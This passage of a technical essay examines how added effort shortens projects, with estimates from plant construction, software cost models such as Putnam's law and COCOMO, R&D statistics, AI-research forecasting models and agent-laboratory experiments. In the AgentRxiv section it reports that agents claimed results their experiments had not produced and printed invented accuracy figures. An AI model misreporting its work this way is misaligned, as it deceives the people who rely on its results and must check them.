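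Unrecorded differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern without any waste. Suppose an easy refinery takes 24 months and costs $100 million, while one on a difficult site takes 36 months and costs $200 million. If η is 1 for both, finishing a month sooner would add $4.3 million to the cost of the first and $5.7 million to the cost of the second. But an analyst who can't see the difference in difficulty would find that the faster refinery took 12 months less and cost $100 million less. That looks like a saving of $8.3 million for each month cut from the schedule, even though hurrying either project would have raised its cost.

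The characteristics that Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida linked to efficient use of time give some support to each explanation. Firms with more management experience and research spending did better, as one would expect if poor management wastes time. But projects also did better in richer and more politically stable countries. If a conflict closes a building site for six months, the plant takes longer to build and costs more, but the firm hasn't wasted the time, and hiring more workers wouldn't have recovered it. Even the result for experienced firms is ambiguous, because they may be better at avoiding difficult projects.

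Larger firms also used time more efficiently, while Teece found that large firms faced higher values of η. Both results can be true if firms that waste little time already complete projects in close to the minimum time.

A better test would use something that makes firms hurry regardless of how difficult their plants are. An unexpected rise in the price of fuel might work, since it makes every month of early production more valuable. If firms then built similar plants both faster and more cheaply than before, waste would be the better explanation. The analyst would have to account for contractors raising their prices in the same boom.

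Even if builders can often save time at no extra cost, people who are still learning may not be able to. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, studied fertility clinics in the United Kingdom and found that those which accumulated experience faster had lower success rates. The difference was larger for clinics that mainly treated complex cases. Clinics that grow quickly may differ in other ways, and the study measured success rates rather than completion times, but learning from cases is closer to research than construction is.

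### Why a negative η has no useful conversion

The formula ε = 1/(1 + η) still gives a number when η is negative, but the number can be absurd. Suppose a plant takes 30 months, and finishing one month sooner saves $6.3 million. The value of ε then depends on how much the plant cost in the first place:

| Cost at 30 months | Cost at 29 months | Change in yearly spending | η | ε from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
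| $400 million | $393.7 million | +1.8% | −0.47 | 1.9 |
| $200 million | $193.7 million | +0.2% | −0.94 | 18 |
| $150 million | $143.7 million | −0.9% | −1.27 | −3.8 |

In the second row, yearly spending rises by only 0.2%, so under the formula that small increase in effort accounts for the full month saved. In the third row, yearly spending is lower for the faster plant, so the formula implies that extra spending would delay it.

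The arithmetic is correct, but ε measures what happens when a sponsor adds effort and the quality of management stays the same. If the firm saved the month by ordering its pipes on time, the added effort was roughly zero. If the faster plant was easier to build, the difference in time was not a speedup. The 459 projects are good evidence that real projects often have slack in their schedules or face obstacles that records don't show, but they can't be used to estimate what more money would have achieved.

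### Putnam's fourth-power law

Software is closer to research than construction is, because most of its cost is the work of people solving problems. The best-known claim about its time–cost trade-off is also one of the most extreme. In 1978, Lawrence Putnam, a consultant who had studied US Army software, published an equation linking a program's size to the total effort K and the development time T:

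Size = c × K^(1/3) × T^(4/3)

Size is the number of lines of source code, and c is a "technology constant" that is higher when programmers have better tools and computers. Solving for effort gives

K = Size³ / (c³ × T⁴)

For a given program, total effort is therefore inversely proportional to the fourth power of the schedule, so η is 4 and ε is 0.2. Finishing 10% sooner takes 52% more work and 69% more staff. Doubling the staff shortens the schedule by only 13%.

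Putnam, in *Software Costing and Life Cycle Control*, presented this mainly as good news for patient managers, who could halve their costs by taking "3 or 4 months longer". On a two-year project, his formula gives a saving of 38% for three extra months and 46% for four. He also described a two-year project whose cost falls to a ninth when its managers allow three more months, buy a dedicated computer that raises c by a factor of 1.6, and cut the program's size by 10%. The longer schedule reduces the cost by a factor of only 1.6, while the computer reduces it by a factor of 4.1, because effort depends on the cube of c. A small error in estimating c can therefore hide a large effect of the schedule or be mistaken for one.

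According to QSM, the company Putnam founded, every project also has a minimum development time, which adding people cannot shorten. Putnam found that K/T³ has a roughly constant maximum for software of a given type. Since K rises as T falls, each program reaches that maximum at one particular duration. The elasticity of 0.2 applies only to longer schedules, and at that duration ε is zero.

### Nine projects and a circular test

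Putnam derived the exponent of 4 from a comparison between projects. He measured productivity as lines of code per unit of effort, and defined a project's difficulty as K/T². In his data, productivity fell as the two-thirds power of difficulty:

Size/K = c × (K/T²)^(−2/3)

Putnam multiplied both sides by K to get the software equation. According to *Putnam's software equation debunked* (2024), a post on the software data blog Shape of Code, Putnam's graph showed 13 projects, and he fitted one line to nine of them and two more lines to two projects each.

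Nine projects are too few to estimate the exponent as precisely as the method needs. If the exponent is −b instead of −2/3, the same algebra gives η = 2b/(1 − b), so η is 3 when b is 0.6 and 6 when b is 0.75. The blog's fit to the points gave an exponent of −0.7, which makes η 4.7 and ε 0.18.

A second problem, which more data wouldn't fix, is that effort appears on both sides of the comparison and duration enters only through K/T². Suppose large projects are less productive than small ones whatever their schedules, with productivity falling as K^(−0.2), and suppose duration grows as the cube root of effort. Schedule then has no effect on the work required, so η is 0 and ε is 1. But K/T² grows as K^(1/3), so productivity falls as the 0.6th power of Putnam's difficulty, and his method would give an η of 3 and an ε of 0.25. Simulations in *Putnam's Effort-Duration Trade-Off Law* (Suelmann,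 2014) confirmed that Putnam's method can produce a trade-off between effort and duration where none exists.

Putnam believed that data on more than 400 systems, assembled at the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, verified his equation. No single technology constant fitted them all, so he used about a dozen, ranging from roughly 600 to 14,000. Because effort depends on the cube of the constant, the equation can give efforts that differ by a factor of more than 12,000 for a program of the same size and schedule. An analyst with that much freedom could fit many other exponents as well.

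His company, QSM, later tried to test the exponent directly. By 1984 it had data on 750 projects, according to its *Familiar Metric Management*. Three groups of projects with similar size and productivity, 23 projects in all, gave an estimate of 4.17 for η. Five larger groups, matched on the ratio of size to productivity, gave 3.63. Samuel Conte and his co-authors pointed out that QSM had calculated the productivity figures from the fourth-power law itself. QSM accepted that this made the test circular.

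QSM then compared teams by size, a comparison that doesn't depend on the equation. For programs of about 100,000 lines, teams that peaked at 20 or more people used 178 person-months and took 8.9 months. Teams of five or fewer used 24.5 person-months and took 9.1 months. These figures don't fit an η between 3 and 5, although QSM considered them consistent with it. At an η of 4, seven times the work should have cut the schedule to about 5.5 months. Taken literally, the figures give an η of 89 and an ε of 0.01. Firms probably gave the large teams harder programs, a difference that lines of code don't capture.

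### Larger systems and faster schedules

Software estimators use two opposite relations between effort and duration. Across programs of different sizes, more effort goes with a longer schedule, because larger programs take more work and more time. For a given program, more effort goes with a shorter schedule.

Both relations appear in Putnam's work. His simulations for a typical government project gave 29 months and 993 person-months for a system of 100,000 lines, and 58 months and 7,782 person-months for one of 500,000. The larger system takes twice as long, with an average staff of 134 instead of 34. Treating this difference as a trade-off between staff and time would give an ε of −0.5, which would mean that extra programmers delay the work. But by the same equation, giving the larger system 10% more time would reduce its total effort by 32%.

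QSM's *impossible region revisited* reports that the typical duration in months of software projects completed in this century is 2.0 times the cube root of the effort in person-months, so a project of 1,000 person-months takes about 20 months. Putnam's early data gave a multiplier of 2.15, and data from Barry Boehm, another pioneer of software estimation, gave 2.5. The relation has held up well for forty years, but it describes how long projects of different sizes usually take. It doesn't predict how doubling the staff on one of them would change its duration.

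Confusing the two relations can make a calculation contradict itself. If a sponsor wants a program 25% sooner and the hurry raises total effort by 43%, putting the higher effort into the cube-root formula would lengthen the schedule by 13%. The *COCOMO Reference Manual*, a guide to the estimation model that Boehm developed, avoids this by calculating the normal schedule from the effort before the increase for hurrying is added.

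### What COCOMO charges for haste

Boehm's Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, first appeared in 1981. An estimator enters the program's size and rates the project on features such as the experience of the staff, and the model gives a normal amount of effort and a normal schedule. A sponsor who wants the program sooner pays a penalty in extra work. COCOMO II, calibrated on 161 industry projects and released in 2000, nearly doubled the penalties. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, give both sets, which convert as follows:

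| Schedule, as a share of normal | Extra work, COCOMO 81 | ε | Extra work, COCOMO II | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 8% | 0.68 | 14% | 0.55 |
| 75% | 23% | 0.58 | 43% | 0.45 |

These are averages from the normal schedule down to the shorter one. In COCOMO II, the step from 85% to 75% alone has an η of 1.8 and an ε of 0.36. Lengthening the schedule beyond normal doesn't change the total effort in the model, so a smaller team takes proportionally longer and ε is 1. The elasticity therefore falls as the team grows, as it does on the curves for plants and new products.

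*Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort in COCOMO II Model* notes that COCOMO II allows schedules to be compressed by no more than 25%. At that limit, the average staff is 1.9 times normal. *A theorem of software engineering* (Meyer, 2019) cites Boehm in support of a "Shortest Possible Schedule" for every project, although this theorem summarises experience and isn't a mathematical proof. If the 25% limit is real, ten times the staff can't save more time than twice the staff, and ε over the whole tenfold increase is at most 0.125.

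Project records don't show a clear barrier at 75%. Yang and colleagues compared each project's duration with the schedule predicted by COCOMO. Of 99 projects in the COCOMO II data whose staff had reported a normal schedule, 19 took less than 77% of the predicted time. Some of these may have been easier than assumed in the model, so they don't disprove the limit, but they show that the predicted schedules are too inaccurate to locate it.

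### Re-estimates between no trade-off and the fourth power

Yang and colleagues also re-estimated the penalties. They divided each project's actual effort by the effort COCOMO would predict with no penalty for haste, then took the median ratio for each reported level of schedule compression. In the data from 161 projects, the ratio was 1.94 for schedules reported as 75% of normal and 1.04 for normal schedules. In a newer set of 192 projects, almost half of them from the earlier set, the ratios were 1.62 and 0.98. The hurried projects therefore took 87% more work than the normal ones in the first set and 65% more in the second, which gives ε values of 0.32 and 0.36.

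The second value matches the one from Mansfield's product innovations, but only about a dozen projects in each set reported the strongest compression. The reports were also unreliable, since in the older set only 26 of the 161 projects reported a compression that agreed with the one calculated from their dates. A team whose project ran into trouble may remember the schedule as tight, in which case the trouble caused both the extra work and the report of compression. This would make η too high and ε too low. With the new penalties, the model estimated 76% of projects to within 30%, up from 72%, so for about a quarter of projects the remaining error was still comparable to the penalty.

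Other datasets show weaker trade-offs, or none. D. Ross Jeffery examined 47 commercial projects in 1987 and, as Shape of Code reports, found this relation:

Size/K = c × K^(−0.47) × T^(−0.05)

In Putnam's equation, the exponent on T is +1.33. Jeffery's figures give an η of about −0.1 and an ε of about 1.1, so the total work for a program of given size hardly depended on its schedule. But if harder programs took both more work and more time, that could have masked a real increase in work from shortening the schedule.

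Gaffney, Valerdi and Ross (2009), in *Approaches to Calculating Systems Engineering Schedule in Parametric Cost Models*, give three equations fitted to project data, with η values of 0.88, 0.085 and −0.68. They treat the last as a case where effort and time can't be traded. An earlier presentation by Gaffney (2008) includes an equation with the same exponent as Putnam's, in which finishing 4% sooner takes 16% more effort. Gaffney comments that some people would consider this unrealistic.

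| Estimate | η | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam's equation | 4 | 0.20 |
| Yang and colleagues, 161 projects | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Yang and colleagues, 192 projects | 1.7 | 0.36 |
| COCOMO II, 25% compression | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Gaffney and colleagues, first equation | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| COCOMO 81, 25% compression | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gaffney and colleagues, second equation | 0.085 | 0.92 |
| Jeffery, 47 projects | −0.1 | (1.1) |

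Commercial estimating tools give different results even for small schedule changes. According to Yang and colleagues, PRICE-S applies no penalty within about 10% of its reference schedule, while SEER-SEM treats anything faster than its optimal schedule as impossible. For a project sped up by 5%, PRICE-S implies an ε of 1 and SEER-SEM an ε of 0, although part of the gap may come from how each tool defines its starting schedule.

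Putnam's value is well outside the range of 1 to 2 that Graves reported for η in research and development generally. It deserves little weight, because Putnam derived it from a comparison that can produce an apparent trade-off where none exists, and his company's matched tests assumed the result they were meant to test. The COCOMO figures and the re-estimates by Yang and colleagues are better evidence for the effect of hurrying a software project, and they give an ε of about 0.3 to 0.6. But they only cover schedules up to 25% shorter than normal, and a 25% cut requires 1.6 to 2.5 times the usual staff.

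## Estimates from national, scientific-field and AI research statistics

Extra effort may speed up a research field more than it would any single project. A field that receives more money can start new projects as well as expand existing ones, whereas a hurried software project has to put its extra programmers to work on the same program.

Suppose a field has ten laboratories, and doubling the staff of each would raise the field's rate of progress by 32%. The exponent is then 0.40, since 2^0.40 is 1.32. If a funder instead founds ten more laboratories of the original size, and 30% of their work duplicates other laboratories' work, progress rises by 70% and the exponent is 0.77. The new researchers may also be less able, because the people best suited to the field were already in it. If they are 80% as productive as the existing researchers, progress rises by only 56% and the exponent is 0.64.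 With enough duplication and sufficiently unproductive recruits, the exponent would fall below 0.40.

Statistics on whole fields and countries combine all these effects. Economists use these statistics to estimate λ, the exponent on parallel effort in the research production function. This exponent equals ε when effort is constant. Because λ describes progress in general, such as the growth of crop yields, it overstates the gain for a single goal if new staff spread over many topics.

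### Why steady growth hides the exponent

The production function is dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ, where L is research effort per year and A is the level of technology. Dividing by A and taking logarithms gives an equation that an analyst can fit to data:

ln(g_A) = ln(δ) + λ ln(L) − (1 − φ) ln(A)

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology. The regression compares years with the same level of technology but different amounts of research. If technology grew faster in the years with more research, λ is positive.

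In most fields, no such years exist, because effort and technology have both risen steadily. If both grow at constant rates, the left side of the equation doesn't change, so the two changing terms on the right must cancel:

λ × g_L = (1 − φ) × g_A

λ/(1 − φ) = g_A/g_L

The growth rates determine the ratio λ/(1 − φ), often called the return to research, but not λ itself. Slow progress despite rapidly growing effort could mean that researchers duplicate one another's work (a low λ) or that new ideas are getting harder to find (a low φ).

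For example, suppose effort has grown by 5% a year and technology by 1.5%, so the ratio is 0.3. This history fits exactly with either λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3.33, or λ = 0.3 and 1 − φ = 1. The table shows how long a further 20% improvement in technology would take under each explanation, using continuous growth rates.

| Future effort | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 5% a year | 12.2 years | 12.2 years |
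| Stays at today's level | 16.7 years | 13.3 years |
| Rises tenfold now, then grows at 5% a year | 1.6 years | 6.4 years |

Both explanations also give the same forecast as long as the trend continues. Their forecasts differ only when effort departs from the trend, which is when a forecaster needs λ.

### Estimates for the American economy

The production function, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, generalises an earlier model by Paul Romer in which λ and φ are both 1 and the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Romer's model doesn't fit US data from 1948 to 2014. Research input grew by 5.15% a year over that period, or almost thirtyfold in total, but the growth rate of productivity did not rise nearly as much.

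Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared four ways of estimating the equation. The simplest is to divide the two growth rates. The others are linear regression, maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable) and Bayesian inference (combining scarce data with prior beliefs). For the whole economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It grew by 1.41% a year, so the simple ratio is 1.41/5.15, or 0.27.

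The best-known estimate comes from Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. They divided American spending on intellectual property by researchers' wages to get the number of researchers, and found that 1 − φ is about 3.1. Erdil and colleagues point out that this result assumes λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, 1 − φ would be about 1.6, and the trend would fit just as well. The study does not estimate how much duplication slows research, though it is often cited as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

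Erdil and colleagues then fitted the same data by maximum likelihood, without fixing λ. Their best estimate was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.9. That range includes both 0, which would justify counting years, and 1, which would justify counting researcher-years. Once they excluded fits in which more research slowed progress, they estimated the ratio far more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

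The estimate of λ is imprecise, even with 67 years of data, because the logarithms of research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. This correlation reduces the effective number of observations for separating λ from φ to 1 − 0.974², or about 5%, of the total, which is equivalent to about three independent years. Another half-century of steady growth would add only two or three more independent years.

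The data don't clearly show that λ is above zero. A test of that hypothesis gave a p-value of 0.13, and λ was negative in 6 of 100 fits to resampled data. It would be strange if research had no effect on technology, so this is better read as a weakness of the data than as evidence for counting calendar years instead of research effort.

The choice of what to count adds further uncertainty. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to study the falling price of light but couldn't decide whose research to include, since electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed. In a new field, this choice can change the estimate severalfold. If an algorithm's efficiency improves by 20% a year, while the specialists working on it grow by 40% a year and the wider field by 10%, the return to research is 0.5 by the narrow count and 2 by the broad one. Measuring the relevant effort badly also makes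 λ look too low. A change in patent law can double the number of patents without changing the amount of research. An analyst who uses patents to measure effort would then conclude that doubling effort achieved nothing.

### Patents, countries and research grants

Comparing many countries or firms helps because their research efforts don't all grow at the same rate. The appendix to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects such estimates. The exponents that appear to apply to research effort range from 0.12 to 0.34 in American patent studies and from 0.20 to 0.85 in Porter and Stern's studies of OECD countries. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) noted that published results vary so much that the size of the effect is hard to assess, and statistically analysed the whole literature. Erdil and colleagues summarise the finding as fairly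 strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which implies a λ well below 1.

These comparisons have the same weakness as those between finished projects. A country may do more research because it has better universities or more promising opportunities, which would raise its output anyway. Economists can reduce this problem with natural experiments in funding. For example, when an agency ranks grant applications and funds those above a cut-off, the applicants just above and just below it should be nearly equal in quality, so a later difference in their output is probably due to the money.

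Even then, the analyst must know how much effort the grant added. Suppose a grant raises a laboratory's budget by 30% and its output of papers by 7%. The output elasticity is ln(1.07)/ln(1.30), or 0.26. But if the laboratories that just missed the grant replaced half the money from other sources, the difference in budgets is 13%, and the elasticity is 0.55.

Turning an output elasticity into a time elasticity takes a further assumption. Let the output elasticity be e, so that a field with effort r produces papers at a rate proportional to r^e. If the goal requires a fixed number N of equally useful papers, then

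T = N/(c × r^e)

where c is a constant, and ε equals e. The same holds if each paper has an equal small chance of containing the breakthrough. But if more papers written at the same time are more likely to overlap, the field needs more of them. Suppose e is 0.6, and each doubling of effort makes the average paper 10% less useful for reaching the goal. Doubling effort then speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.6 × 0.9, or 1.36, and ε is 0.45.

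Results for grant winners also differ from results for the field. If a funded laboratory publishes a discovery six months before a rival would have, its output rises by one paper, but the field gets the discovery only six months sooner. But the laboratory's findings may also help laboratories that did not win grants, a benefit that comparing winners with losers would miss. An elasticity of papers or patents is therefore a starting point for ε, not an estimate of it. For example, the American patent figures of 0.12 to 0.34 would be too low if firms patent a smaller share of their inventions as they grow.

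### Labour and computing in five decades of AI

In AI research, effort includes computing power as well as people. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, related AI output over about five decades to both inputs:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is output per year, such as papers or patents, K is the stock of computing power, and L is the number of people in computing occupations relevant to AI research. A is a constant here. With these exponents, 1% more researchers raise output by 0.8%, and 1% more computing power raises it by 0.2%.

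Douglas and Verstyuk estimated only A, which sets the overall level of the curve, from the AI series. They set one exponent to 0.2, the share of income that doesn't go to pay in American research and development organisations generally, because an input's share of income equals its elasticity in a competitive market. The other exponent is 0.8 because they required the two to add up to 1.

The resulting curve accounts for 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents and between 66% and 79% in measures of AI performance. A good fit is easy to obtain when every series rises for decades, so it is weak evidence about the labour exponent. Computing power doubled about every two years, while papers and patents doubled about every ten. At these rounded rates, an exponent of 0.2 on computing would produce a doubling every ten years without any growth in labour. An index combining thousands of machine-learning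 benchmarks grew faster than papers and patents, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing power, which they assumed to be constant, has risen.

The requirement that the exponents add up to 1 matters even more for timing. It means that doubling both researchers and computing power always doubles output, so the model assumes that λ is 1 and that no effort is duplicated. The model's fit therefore can't be evidence that researcher-years are the right thing to count.

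Using pay at AI companies rather than at research organisations in general would also change the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. By the same reasoning, the labour exponent would be about 0.33. Doubling the number of researchers while computing stays fixed would then speed up research by 26%, compared with 74% at an exponent of 0.8.

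### Whether computing limits the value of more researchers

A cost share describes the effect of a small change. The effect of ten times as many researchers depends on how easily people can replace computing power, for instance by designing experiments more carefully so that fewer are needed. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of computing to staff when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce computing. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing eventually stops extra researchers from speeding up the work, and at 0 they add nothing unless computing grows too.

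*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The baseline regression relates research computing per employee to wages and computing prices, and gives a σ of 2.58. The alternative counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, which requires adding training computing to the regression. Its estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model does not allow negative values.

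The table assumes that λ is 0.75, that computing stays fixed, and that labour and computing initially contribute equally. The 0.61 comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which uses it for the related trade-off between human researchers and computers running AI researchers.

| σ | Speed of research with 10 times the researchers | Speed with 100 times | ε over the tenfold increase |
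|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.1 times | 14.5 times | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.4 times | 5.6 times | 0.38 |
| 0.61 | 1.8 times | 2.1 times | 0.25 |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |

ε is 0.375 in each of the first three rows for a 1% increase in researchers. These rows differ only for large increases, so companies would not see the differences from hiring a few more people.

Neither estimate of σ is reliable. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* assumes it is one third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the alternative version, this fixed ratio means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show what would happen if it did. Training computing also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps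 explain why the fit accounts for 98% of the variation.

The one-third figure is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two sources may define research differently, and a constant error wouldn't affect the baseline estimate. But if the ratio changed as the companies grew, both values of σ could be wrong.

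The alternative is still worth taking seriously, because adding training computing to the regression completely changed σ, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input. A forecaster who expects the number of researchers to grow much faster than computing power should therefore use an ε for labour alone, and should expect that ε to fall as the imbalance grows.

### The exponents in recent AI forecasting models

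Forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself depend on similar exponents, but many require only the return to research, λ/(1 − φ). This ratio determines whether progress can keep accelerating when AI systems do the research and neither computing power nor human staff grows. In the simplest models with full automation, a return above 1 means that each improvement adds enough research capacity to find the next one faster.

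Cunningham and colleagues estimate this return at 1. They assume that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls to a third each year while research effort triples, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3). Their measure of effort combines researchers, computing for experiments and computing for running AI systems that help with research, weighted by spending. Nobody outside the companies knows those weights, but they don't matter if the first two inputs both triple and the third is still small. The third may be growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research computing devoted to its internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is more than tripling each year, the return is below 1.

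The rate of technical progress is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when counting all improvements in method. With effort tripling each year, these imply returns of 0.37 to 2.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates a return of 1.07 from similar data, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and lists published central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

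A return of 1.89 is consistent with a λ of 1 and a 1 − φ of 0.53, but also with a λ of 0.4 and a 1 − φ of 0.21. Ten times the effort would make research ten times faster in the first case and 2.5 times faster in the second, so the return alone doesn't imply that ε is above 1, or even high.

Dividing the growth rate of technology by that of effort also assumes that technology growth has had time to adjust to effort growth. This may not hold for the leading AI companies, where staff has grown unusually fast since late 2022. Suppose λ and 1 − φ are both 0.5, so the true return is 1, and the growth of effort jumps from 35% a year to 136%. Because technology growth adjusts gradually, the ratio of its continuous growth rate to that of effort would average about 0.5 over the next three years, so the estimated return would be about half the true one.

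Models that forecast dates need a value for λ or ε itself, and they usually assume one. Gan assumes an ε of 1/2 for computing power, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a λ of 0.75. Gan's numerical scenario also draws on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects 18 months to pass between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This forecast doesn't determine ε, because a modeller can match the 18 months with any value of ε by adjusting how strongly AI capability speeds up research.

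The choice of ε still affects policy questions. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year. If a regulator halved the computing available for research throughout the period, the 18 months would become 20.6 months at an ε of 0.25 and 23 months at 0.75.

| Source | Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | Labour exponent | 0.8 | Assumed, from pay shares and constant returns |
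| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | λ | 0.75 | Assumed |
| Gan | ε for computing power | 0.5 | Assumed, as an illustration |
| AI Futures Project, as used by Gan | Length of the final stage | 18 months | Elicited judgement |
| Cunningham and colleagues | λ/(1 − φ) | 1 | Measured growth rates, with an assumption about total effort |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | λ/(1 − φ), for efficiency | 1.07 | Measured growth rates |
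| *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* | σ | 2.58 or −0.10 | Estimated, with research computing assumed |

None of the values of λ or ε in the table is a measurement, and those based on data describe other quantities. A forecaster who uses 0.5 or 0.75 from these models is therefore relying on a guess. Both values are plausible, since they lie within the wide range from studies of countries and above the American patent estimates.

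AI companies could narrow the range fairly cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with twice both. The last answer gives λ directly. If managers expected 1.6 times the progress from doubling both, λ would be 0.68, and if they expected 1.3 times the progress from doubling only the researchers, ε for labour alone would be 0.38. These answers would share a weakness with Mansfield's and Teece's interviews, since managers would be describing a laboratory they had never run. Cunningham and colleagues think randomly assigning staff and computing to research teams would be more informative but expensive, and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost.

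## Experiments and workplace data on adding AI labour

DuPont built its chemical plant only once, so nobody knows how long it would have taken with twice the crew. AI agents make that kind of comparison much easier. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out step by step, for instance by writing and running code. An experimenter can give a task to one copy of an agent and then to three copies, which have no memory of the first trial. The extra copies are as able as the original, and a computer records how long each one ran and what it cost.

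Results still depend partly on chance, because the same agent may choose a different approach each time. A reliable comparison therefore needs many repetitions, but these take hours rather than years and cost dollars rather than millions.

### One laboratory of agents against three

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) came close to running this test. Each of its "laboratories" was a team of agents that read earlier papers, planned and ran an experiment, and wrote a paper about the result. The goal was to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The model initially solved 70.2% of them.

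First, a single laboratory wrote 40 papers, reading five of its own earlier ones each time. Then three identical laboratories worked at the same time, and each could read the others' papers as soon as they appeared.

| | One laboratory | Three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
| Running time | 50.6 hours | 57.3, 64.0 and 42.4 hours |
| Cost | $92.0 | $279.6 |
| Papers needed to reach 76.2% | 23 | 7 |
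| Best accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |

Schmidgall and Moor reported the 76.2% milestone in papers, not hours, but the average time per paper gives an estimate. The single laboratory took about 1.27 hours per paper, so 23 papers took roughly 29 hours. The three laboratories averaged 1.36 hours, so if each had written seven papers, they reached 76.2% after about 9.5 hours. Three times the effort then made the work 3.05 times faster:

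ε = ln(3.05) / ln(3) = 1.0

The paper doesn't make clear whether each laboratory wrote seven papers or all three wrote seven in total. If seven is the total, each laboratory wrote only two or three, and ε would be about 2. Seven papers per laboratory is more plausible.

Even on that reading, an ε of 1 is based on one milestone in one pair of runs. If the single laboratory had been luckier and reached 76.2% after 12 papers, ε would be 0.42. Luck also affects the final scores. Three more runs of a single laboratory averaged 77.4%, and Schmidgall and Moor compared this with 79.8%, the best result from the three laboratories that shared their papers. A fairer comparison is with the average of those three laboratories, 78.7%, which is 1.3 percentage points higher, or six or seven problems out of 500.

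The costs leave out the time Schmidgall and Moor spent checking code and output by hand before reporting a score. They did this because the agents sometimes reported results that their experiments had not produced, and some of the agents' programs printed invented accuracy figures. At $50 of a person's time per paper, checking would have cost $2,000 for the single laboratory and $6,000 for the three, far more than the agents themselves. Tripling the agents without tripling the checkers could have created a backlog of unconfirmed results.

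### Many short attempts or one long one

Comparing one long attempt by an agent with several short ones that use the same total agent time directly tests whether ε is 1. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time when it has eight hours. Eight copies working in parallel for one hour each use the same total effort but finish in an eighth of the time. If at least one copy succeeds in 40% of cases, splitting the work has not lowered the chance of success, and it is correct to measure effort in total agent-hours.

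If the attempts are independent, eight one-hour copies match the long attempt when each succeeds about 6% of the time. At 10%, the eight copies together succeed 57% of the time and beat the long attempt. At 3%, they succeed only 22% of the time. Short attempts do well when an agent tends to commit early to a bad plan, because a fresh start gives it another chance. Long attempts do well when the solution has too many steps to finish in an hour.

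However, copies of one model are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because they have the same weaknesses. An average success rate of 10% might mean that an agent always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest. Eight copies would then solve no more problems than one.

In one of Schmidgall and Moor's experiments, a laboratory wrote 40 papers without reading its earlier ones, so its attempts couldn't build on one another. Its accuracy stalled between 73.4% and 73.8%, with little improvement after about ten papers, while a laboratory that could read its earlier work reached 78.2% with the same number of papers. Running the 40 unconnected attempts at the same time would have reached 73% many hours sooner, but it would not have reached 76%.

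By contrast, splitting the work among three laboratories that read one another's papers seems to have wasted little effort. Together they needed about 21 papers to reach 76.2%, if the figure of seven papers is per laboratory, and the single laboratory needed 23. For this task, sharing findings mattered more than whether the work was done in parallel. The comparison counts papers instead of hours, and independent attempts might help more on a different task.

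### Picking the best of many attempts

Running many attempts helps only if someone can tell which one succeeded. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A perfect automatic test would find a correct answer whenever there was one, but a person choosing at random would still be right only 10% of the time.

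Imperfect tests fall between these extremes. For example, a test might pass every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, with the sponsor picking at random from the answers that pass.

| Attempts | Chance of a correct choice, perfect test | Chance of a correct choice, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 69% |

With the imperfect test, increasing the number of attempts from 20 to 200 raises the chance of choosing a correct answer by only three percentage points. About 31% of the answers that pass are wrong, and more attempts don't change that share. A better test would help much more than further attempts.

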